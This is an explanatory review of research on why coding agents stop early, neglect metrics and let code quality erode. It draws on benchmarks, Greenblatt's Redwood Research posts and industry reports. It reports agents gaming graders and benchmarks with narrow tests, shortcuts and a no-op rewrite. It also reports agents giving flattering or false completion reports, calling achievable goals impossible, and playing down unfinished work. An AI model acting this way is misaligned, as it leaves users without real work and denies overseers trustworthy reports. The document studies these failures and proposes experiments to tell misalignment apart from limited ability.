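An older benchmark, *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025), gives more reason to suspect a lack of skill. *GSO* describes "lazy optimizations", such as changing compiler settings to no purpose, and reports that OpenAI's o4-mini avoided low-level languages. With ten attempts per task, o4-mini matched the expert on 21.4 per cent of tasks that needed only Python and 4 per cent of the others. Even when given plans based on the expert's solution, it succeeded on only 5.7 per cent of tasks with a single attempt. Avoiding low-level code may have been a reasonable choice for a model that wrote it badly.

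Models have improved since then. The GSO team later reported that Opus 4.5 was the first to reach 25 per cent, and that newer models explored more before committing to an approach. But *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) still found the same kind of failure in October. Of 982 attempts that scored zero, 48.7 per cent had made correct changes that did not improve speed, which the study attributes to difficulty in finding where programs spend their time.

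Agents often don't check whether their changes improve performance. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites data in which 45.7 per cent of the performance changes that agents submitted to software projects described some validation, compared with 63.6 per cent of those by people. In another study it cites, an agent's success rate on 81 performance bugs rose from 3 to 20 per cent when it benchmarked its own fixes. Even an agent that measures performance can miss the reason code is slow. Deng and colleagues note that Python's built-in profiler, which agents often use, can't show what happens inside compiled code.

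### Code quality over many additions

Coding agents are expected to keep their code clean throughout a task, but no single test enforces this. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents write a program and then repeatedly extend their own code as new requirements arrive. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text, then adds support for other languages, search by code structure, and automatic fixes. An agent that builds the first version around Python alone will have to rework it later.

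Orlanski and colleagues track two signs of decline and do not show either score to the agent. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. Structural erosion measures how far complexity has piled up in a few functions. Each function gets a weight,

weight = number of separate paths through the function × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one function with 12 paths and 100 lines, which weighs 120, and four with 5 paths and 16 lines, which weigh 20 each. Its erosion is 120 out of 200, or 0.6.

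Erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. In one run, Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints by adding near-identical branches for each new option. Every checkpoint starts a new session with only the files from the previous checkpoint, so a long conversation can't have caused the decline.

Orlanski and colleagues also examined 473 open-source projects written by people and found that erosion rose in 53 per cent of them, though more slowly than in agents' code. The difference in speed is hard to interpret because an agent's checkpoint adds a whole feature, whereas a human commit may be a small fix.

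The basic prompt asked only for a working solution, so those runs do not show agents ignoring an instruction about quality. Orlanski and colleagues therefore tried a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid. The table shows the results for both prompts.

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passing every test | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
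| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

The instruction made the code much cleaner on average. Quality started at a better level, but in most cases it still declined from one checkpoint to the next. Only GPT-5.4 finished with cleaner code than it started with. Asking for a written plan before any coding had a similar but weaker effect.

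Making the code cleaner may also have made it somewhat less correct, most visibly with GPT-5.5. However, the figures without the quality prompt come from each model's best run, so the loss may be smaller than it looks.

### A score to raise and a cost to hold down

*AGL-Skill* (Tsui, Zhang and Yang, 2026) asked coding agents to improve a second agent, built on the small model GPT-5.4 mini, by editing its prompts, tools and code. The instruction was to raise the second agent's benchmark score while "keeping any increase in per-run cost minimal". Each coding agent had $5, $10 or $25 to spend and a command that measured the score.

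In another version, the scaffold separated the aims, and the coding agent first worked only on the score. Once it had spent about half its budget, the scaffold prompted it to keep the best score and make the second agent cheaper to run. The table shows averages over the three budgets. Running cost is the cost of running the finished agent on the whole test set.

| Benchmark | Score at start | Score, aims together | Score, two phases | Running cost, aims together | Running cost, two phases |
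|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 0.277 | 0.694 | 0.636 | $4.05 | $4.63 |
| OfficeQA | 0.322 | 0.539 | 0.546 | $3.59 | $3.33 |
| ALFWorld | 0.578 | 0.998 | 0.944 | $0.29 | $0.78 |
| SearchQA | 0.764 | 0.824 | 0.823 | $2.45 | $2.63 |
| LiveMath | 0.261 | 0.649 | 0.595 | $1.46 | $1.20 |

When the agents were asked to raise scores and cut running cost together, scores rose on all five benchmarks. Running cost fell on ALFWorld and LiveMath but rose above its starting level on the other three. These increases do not prove that the agents neglected cost, because the prompt allowed them to accept a higher cost when the gain was worth it.

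The large savings came from shortcuts rather than careful economy. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, most coding agents replaced the model with a fixed program. On LiveMath, a multiple-choice test, most answered some questions from patterns in the answer options. Both changes raised scores and cut costs without making the second agent better at such tasks in general.

Splitting the work into phases did not make the finished agents cheaper on average, and the mean score was lower on four of the five benchmarks. Tsui and colleagues attribute most of the score differences to variation between runs. The experiment is also a weak test of the second phase, because some two-phase agents must have stopped before they were told to cut costs. The switch was due at about $12.50 of the $25 budget, but two-phase agents spent an average of only $8.00 on LiveMath and $10.08 on SearchQA.

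### What a measurement in every round changes

A metric that the scaffold measures and returns after each attempt has several advantages over one that the user states once. The latest figure is always near the end of the conversation, so the agent does not depend on compaction to preserve it. The agent can also use the figure to check whether its last change worked, which it cannot do with a repeated verbal reminder. If the scaffold rejects changes that bring no gain, as in Karpathy's loop, a detour leaves less behind for later sessions to copy. These advantages are consistent with the experiments on counting and inherited drift, and PerfAgent's results show that detailed measurements can help agents find larger speedups. Nobody has yet compared a returned metric with a repeated verbal reminder while measuring how agents divide their effort.

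The same arrangement can harm aims that the scaffold does not measure. Suppose the scaffold keeps every change that raises the score, and these changes lower code quality slightly on average. No single change looks alarming, but the total damage grows roughly in proportion to the number of changes kept. In SlopCodeBench, erosion rose by an average of 0.0264 per checkpoint, which would come to about 0.26 after ten checkpoints.

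Ma and colleagues saw this with agents whose only metric was speed. Some replaced a widely used function throughout the program or added caches that any part of the code could change, which made the project harder to maintain. Others wrote code that was fast only for the exact data in the timing script. One agent rewrote an operation that should transform a table so that it returned the table unchanged. The timing script still ran, but other code that relied on the operation would have broken.

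A scaffold can catch some of this by running more tests or timing the program on data the agent has not seen. Readability is harder to protect because no single number measures it. An agent that had to keep SlopCodeBench's erosion score low could split a long function into many small ones that are just as hard to follow.

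## Competing explanations and how they fare

AI companies publish little about how they train their agents, so outsiders have to infer from observed behavior why agents stop early and lose sight of their metric. Five explanations come up repeatedly, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Training rewarded runs that finished early, skipped parts likely to fail, or ended before a cut-off | Agents stop near limits that applied in training, and skip parts where a failure would show |
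| Effort falls as the context window fills | Agents work longer or harder when the conversation is short |
| The agent underestimates what is achievable | Telling it how good the result can be improves its work |
| The scaffold mistakes a progress report for completion | The word "continue" is enough to get the rest of the work |
| The agent judges poorly which work is worth doing | Extra time goes into tweaks, and better information helps more than orders to persist |

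Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a model that expects too little most likely acquired that habit in training. Researchers can still change one suspected cause, hold the others fixed and see whether the agent behaves differently.

### The context window

In his Redwood Research post on misalignment, Greenblatt reports that his Opus 4.5 agents often stopped just before their context window of 200,000 tokens ran out. Opus 4.6 has a window of 1 million tokens and tended to stop at roughly 500,000 to 700,000, though the problem was less severe.

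Neither a fixed limit on effort nor avoidance of the context limit explains both numbers on its own. If effort ran out after a fixed amount of text, Opus 4.6 should also have stopped at about 200,000 tokens. If agents stopped only to avoid the end of the window, it should have used most of the 300,000 to 500,000 tokens it had left. The two models may behave differently, and Greenblatt is giving impressions, not counts. His scaffold also tended to keep agents away from the limit, so he can't say whether Opus 4.6 would have rushed to finish near it as Opus 4.5 did.

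He suspects that Opus 4.5 was trying to finish before compaction. Some scaffolds in its training may have handled compaction badly or not at all, so runs that exceeded the context window failed.

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) comes closer to an experiment. After Cognition moved its coding agent, Devin, to Sonnet 4.5, the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety". Instructions at the start of the prompt were not enough to prevent it, so Cognition repeated them at the end. Cognition then found that enabling a 1-million-token window but capping Devin's use at 200,000 tokens worked well.

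With that setting the model behaved normally, even though the limit on conversation length had not changed. The shortcuts therefore depended on how much room the model expected to have, and conversation length alone cannot explain them. This supports Greenblatt's idea about cut-offs in training. But Cognition gives no figures and describes only one model, which is now old.

Sonnet 4.5 also wrote more notes and summaries when its context window was shorter. In some cases it used more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem, so a model that predicts it will run out of context may neglect the metric as well as stop early.

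Fulcrum's restarts and frequent compaction kept agents working longer, which is the best support for the idea that effort falls as the context window fills. But a shorter conversation also leaves more room in the window, so this result fits the cut-off explanation too. Neither explanation accounts for some other stops. GPT-6 Astra typically first claimed completion within minutes, probably long before its window was nearly full. The agent on the Erdős problem resumed work after a person sent it one sentence, which did not shorten its conversation.

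### What training may have rewarded

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a set of tests, a person or another model. If it can't distinguish finished work from work that only looks finished, both earn the same reward, even though work that only looks finished usually takes less effort.

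Greenblatt guesses that a penalty for long runs during training could have taught models to finish early. On tasks that are hard to grade, skipping a part without mentioning it may have scored better than attempting it and visibly failing. That would explain why his agents left out the harder parts, and why they preferred narrow tests, which were sure to pass, to a test of the whole program. He thinks the agent in the refactoring may have kept the old functions because training had made it reluctant both to change existing tests, which can be a way to cheat, and to make them fail.

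Training can cause early stops. In *Done, But Still Working*, fine-tuning on runs cut off at random moments taught a model to quit early. Second-hand evidence also suggests that Anthropic has adjusted its training. In the LessWrong comments on the Redwood Research post, one person said that a company that supplies training tasks to Anthropic had told them privately, at least a month before the post appeared, about new Anthropic rules against some of these behaviours. Opus 4.7 came out a few days after the post, and the commenter found it better at completing whole tasks. Nobody else can check the conversation, and the new model differs from the old one in many other ways.

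Yuqian Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* gives a more specific account, drawn from reinforcement-learning work on large agents. In their written reasoning, Fu's agents guessed which tests the grader would probably run. They then wrote a couple of easy tests and stopped as soon as those passed, leaving unusual cases untested and the real requirement unmet. The agents did just enough to satisfy the grader they imagined. Fu doesn't call this reward hacking, because they didn't tamper with the tests or store the expected answers. Forcing the agent to loop, or training it on better examples, helped a lot.

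Fu illustrates the habit with a Google DeepMind experiment in which an agent had to write its own tests and then the code. The agent could learn to test only that an empty list produces an empty list, then write a program that always returns an empty list, which would pass that test but fail nearly any other.

Fu's own observations are hard to check because Fu doesn't name the models, quote their reasoning or give a rate. The published research Fu cites gives only partial support. During one OpenAI training run, the rate at which a model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent on alignment tests, but stayed at zero on capability tests, which are closer to coding tasks. Models may not write down everything that affects their behaviour, so these figures could be too low.

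The bug-fixing runs in *Done, But Still Working* fit Fu's account badly, because the agents were rarely ready to submit when a test they had written first passed. But they were probably different models from Fu's, and their prompt told them to test edge cases.

Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* counts against the explanation that agents stop early because they are generally rewarded for doing so. Ramp, which sells expense-management software, had GPT-5.4 fix bugs with an initial budget of 50,000 tokens per task. The prompt included a running count of the tokens left and a warning that exceeding the budget would fail the task. Ramp checked more than 14,000 messages from several families of models and found no mention of the budget. The agents' average token use hardly changed, even when Ramp told them that using more tokens would lower their score.

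Ramp then made its agents choose whether to continue when their tokens ran out. They continued 97 per cent of the time when continuing was the default, and 79 per cent of the time when the wording was neutral. Greenblatt's agents, by contrast, cited their budgets to justify stopping. Ramp's agents had a clear reason to continue, because stopping meant leaving a pass/fail task unfinished.

So if training is to blame, it probably taught something narrower than a preference for short runs. A grader that misses omissions can't be the full explanation, since the Kaggle agents stopped early although they saw a score after every attempt. Models may instead have learned how much work a task usually takes, though nobody has tested this directly. In his other Redwood Research post, Greenblatt says that companies generally can't train models on runs that use as many resources as real use does. A model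 trained on tasks much smaller than 180 Kaggle experiments might stop after the amount of work those tasks usually took. This fits the AgentGA records, in which effort grew far less than the number of experiments requested. It would also fit cases where agents work too long on bugs that need only one edit.

### Low expectations

The clearest sign that agents underestimate what is achievable comes from Fulcrum's poetry task, where GPT-5.5's score tripled when the prompt included the score it could reach. Similarly, Greenblatt found that when a result was difficult but probably possible, his agents often claimed that it was impossible or that something fundamental stood in the way.

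Agents may also overestimate the time and effort a task will take. One LessWrong commenter wrote that Opus 4.6 often identifies the right solution to a design problem, rejects it as too large or too slow, and applies a superficial fix. When the commenter forces it to undo that fix, it implements the right solution, usually in less time than the superficial one took. Another commenter found that a few setbacks could put Opus 4.5 and 4.6 into a "demoralized" mode in which they cut corners, and that describing a failed test as useful information helped surprisingly well. Neither commenter counted how often these behaviors occurred.

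Fulcrum's prompts did not make agents persist. At the largest budget, agents given these prompts thought more about each result but stopped after fewer labels. Low expectations therefore seem to explain an agent's effort on each attempt better than its decision to stop. The nudge that worked on the Erdős problem contained no target.

A second experiment by Ramp suggests that models forecast poorly but are not especially pessimistic. Ramp took 100 bug-fixing runs that had reached their token limit. Half would have succeeded with more tokens. Ramp gave six models a summary of each run and asked whether to allow more tokens, under a scoring rule that made this worthwhile only if success was more likely than failure. The models were right 49 to 67 per cent of the time, while guessing would have given 50. When Ramp supplied the probability of success for each task, all six made the right choice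 every time, so their earlier errors came from their forecasts.

All six models were also more accurate on runs that deserved more tokens than on runs that did not, so they leaned towards continuing. The low-expectations explanation predicts the opposite, although these models were judging another agent's work. When an invented colleague made a wrong recommendation, the accuracy of five of the six fell to 34 per cent or less. If agents judge their own prospects as poorly and defer as readily, that would help explain why one sentence from a person can restart a run.

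### Reports that the scaffold takes for endings

The four kinds of unwanted stop that Anthropic describes are the best evidence for this explanation, since the word "continue" alone restarted the overnight migration. Anyone with the records can check how common such stops are by reading each run's last message.

This explanation can't account for agents that decide to stop. In Fulcrum's "work harder" loop, a submission never ended the run, yet most of the agents eventually stopped spending labels. Most of the Kaggle agents gave reasons for leaving their allowance unused. The explanation also doesn't cover metric neglect, which happens while the run is still going.

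### Poor judgement about what to work on

The main evidence for this explanation is the tweaks in Greenblatt's AI research task and the functions that agents overlooked in *SWE-fficiency*. More time would not have helped much in such runs unless the agents had also looked elsewhere. PerfAgent's results also support this explanation, since its profiler showed agents where to look.

In his Redwood Research post on large software tasks, Greenblatt reports that after he had patched most of the early stopping in his small research projects, the agents' poor judgement became the biggest obstacle. They made bad choices or considered a result good when it wasn't. He often compensated by having them do the project much more thoroughly, which in effect meant more low-value work.

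He also thinks judgement is improving more slowly than the ability to carry out tasks. He tentatively attributes this to judgement coming mostly from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, unless developers use reinforcement learning on the specific subject. He guesses that pretraining advances two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If he is right, metric neglect caused by poor judgement will outlast early stopping.

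The Kaggle runs fit this explanation worst. Most of the agents that stopped early had found their best score late in the run, so they were still choosing useful work when they quit. They may have misjudged whether another experiment was worthwhile, but they still had ideas that worked. Greenblatt himself suspects that some of the agents' apparent stupidity in his research projects comes from misalignment or bad incentives in training.

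### Misalignment or limited ability

Greenblatt uses "misalignment" to mean that a model is not genuinely trying to do what it is supposed to do. He speculates that current models show "apparent-success-seeking": they try to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. He suspects that this reflects a patchwork of habits that scored well in training, combined with motivated reasoning. He doesn't think the models are planning sabotage or pursuing one coherent goal.

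Greenblatt's main evidence is how agents describe incomplete work. Their closing reports often contain long lists of what they did, sometimes with check marks, and leave out or play down what they didn't do. In one case, an agent ran a script to set up new machines, the script reported errors, and the agent told him that the task was done. When he found that the machines didn't work and asked why, the agent knew that the script had failed.

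Agents usually admit unfinished work when asked, which makes deliberate, sustained deception less likely. It also suggests that the model could have reported the gap without being asked, although a question can prompt a check that the model had not made before. Greenblatt once asked an agent to show him samples from a dataset of multi-step reasoning questions. The agent presented them neatly and did not mention that the questions gave away an intermediate answer. When he asked whether there were any issues, it spotted the flaw at once. It may have noticed the flaw earlier and kept quiet, or it may have looked for one only because he asked. Greenblatt also notes that asking about issues can act as a hint, and one agent kept asking him where the problem was when there was none.

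In the comments on the Redwood Research post, an employee of an AI company agreed that the behaviour is real and said the post had raised their estimate of how misaligned current models are. But the employee argued that the models follow learned rules of thumb and don't act strategically. In the employee's view, the models don't scheme against their developers, generally admit mistakes when asked directly, and do harm mainly by being less useful than they could be.

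Greenblatt agreed with much of this. He had not seen Opus 4.5 or 4.6 make a serious attempt at a cover-up. They had done things that made their mistakes less visible, however, and he suspected this was partly intentional. He was less sure that anyone would notice deliberate concealment if it happened very rarely. He also thought that some OpenAI models, perhaps older ones, had reasoned with moderate skill about how training would score them.

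Another commenter thought Greenblatt had been too mild, because everything in the post looked to them like models trying as hard as they could to do what training would reward. Someone else replied that many of these failures are partly about alignment and partly about ability, and proposed treating them as a problem of observing what AI systems do. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on the site, distinguished an AI that doesn't try very hard from one that tries and makes innocent mistakes. He suggested that the second may be the more serious problem because it is harder to see. Users notice when an agent skips work, but an agent that works hard on a bad idea can convince both itself and its users that the idea is good.

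Greenblatt was asked whether sloppiness comes from limited competence or from models that could do well but are trying to do something else, and he said today's systems are "somewhere in between". That seems right, but the balance probably differs between stopping early and choosing the wrong things to optimise. Many early stops do not come from a lack of ability, because the same model often made further gains after a restart or a short message. Poor choices about what to optimise look more like limited ability. On *GSO*, the older model o4-mini usually failed even with a plan based on the expert's solution, and Kimi K2 had trouble using the profiler's output.

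The two views also lead to different predictions. If the problem is mostly limited ability, better models should reduce it everywhere. Greenblatt expects agents to stop for no good reason much less often, but thinks similar misalignment will very probably persist on work that even experts find hard to check.

### Experiments that would separate the views

Researchers would have to vary whether a grader can see an omission, while keeping the work equally difficult, to separate misalignment from limited ability. They could give an agent a long list of equally important requirements, tell it truthfully that automatic tests cover half of them, and swap the halves in other runs. If the agent seeks apparent success, it should mostly skip whichever requirements the tests don't cover, but if it lacks ability, it should miss the same hard requirements in both versions.

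Just before the agent writes its final report, the scaffold could copy the run and ask the copy for the status of every requirement. It would also ask copies of runs with nothing missing, to measure how often the wording of the question alone produces a false admission. If the copy lists real gaps that the original leaves out of its report, the model had the information. Researchers could also give each skipped requirement to a new agent running on the same model, to see whether it can do the work.

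If, for example, agents skipped 30 per cent of the untested requirements and 5 per cent of the tested ones, and the new agents completed 90 per cent of what was missing, that would be strong evidence for Greenblatt's view. If agents instead missed 15 per cent of both kinds and the new agents usually failed too, limited ability would be the better explanation for that task.

A separate experiment could repeat Cognition's trick and count how often the agent stops early. Researchers would vary the length of the conversation by adding harmless text, and independently vary the size of the context window. If early stops become more frequent as the conversation grows, even when the remaining space is held constant, then effort falls with length. If they instead become more frequent as the remaining space shrinks, the model is stopping to avoid being cut off.

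Neither experiment would show where the habit came from, because finding that out requires control over the training. A laboratory could train two copies of an open model on the same tasks, one in a scaffold that fails any run that outgrows the context window and the other with working compaction. If only the copy trained with cut-offs rushes to finish near the limit, training would explain the stops that Greenblatt and Cognition saw. The laboratory could also train another pair with graders that differ only in whether they detect skipped work. If both copies skipped the same parts and wrote equally flattering reports, Greenblatt's main explanation would be in doubt.
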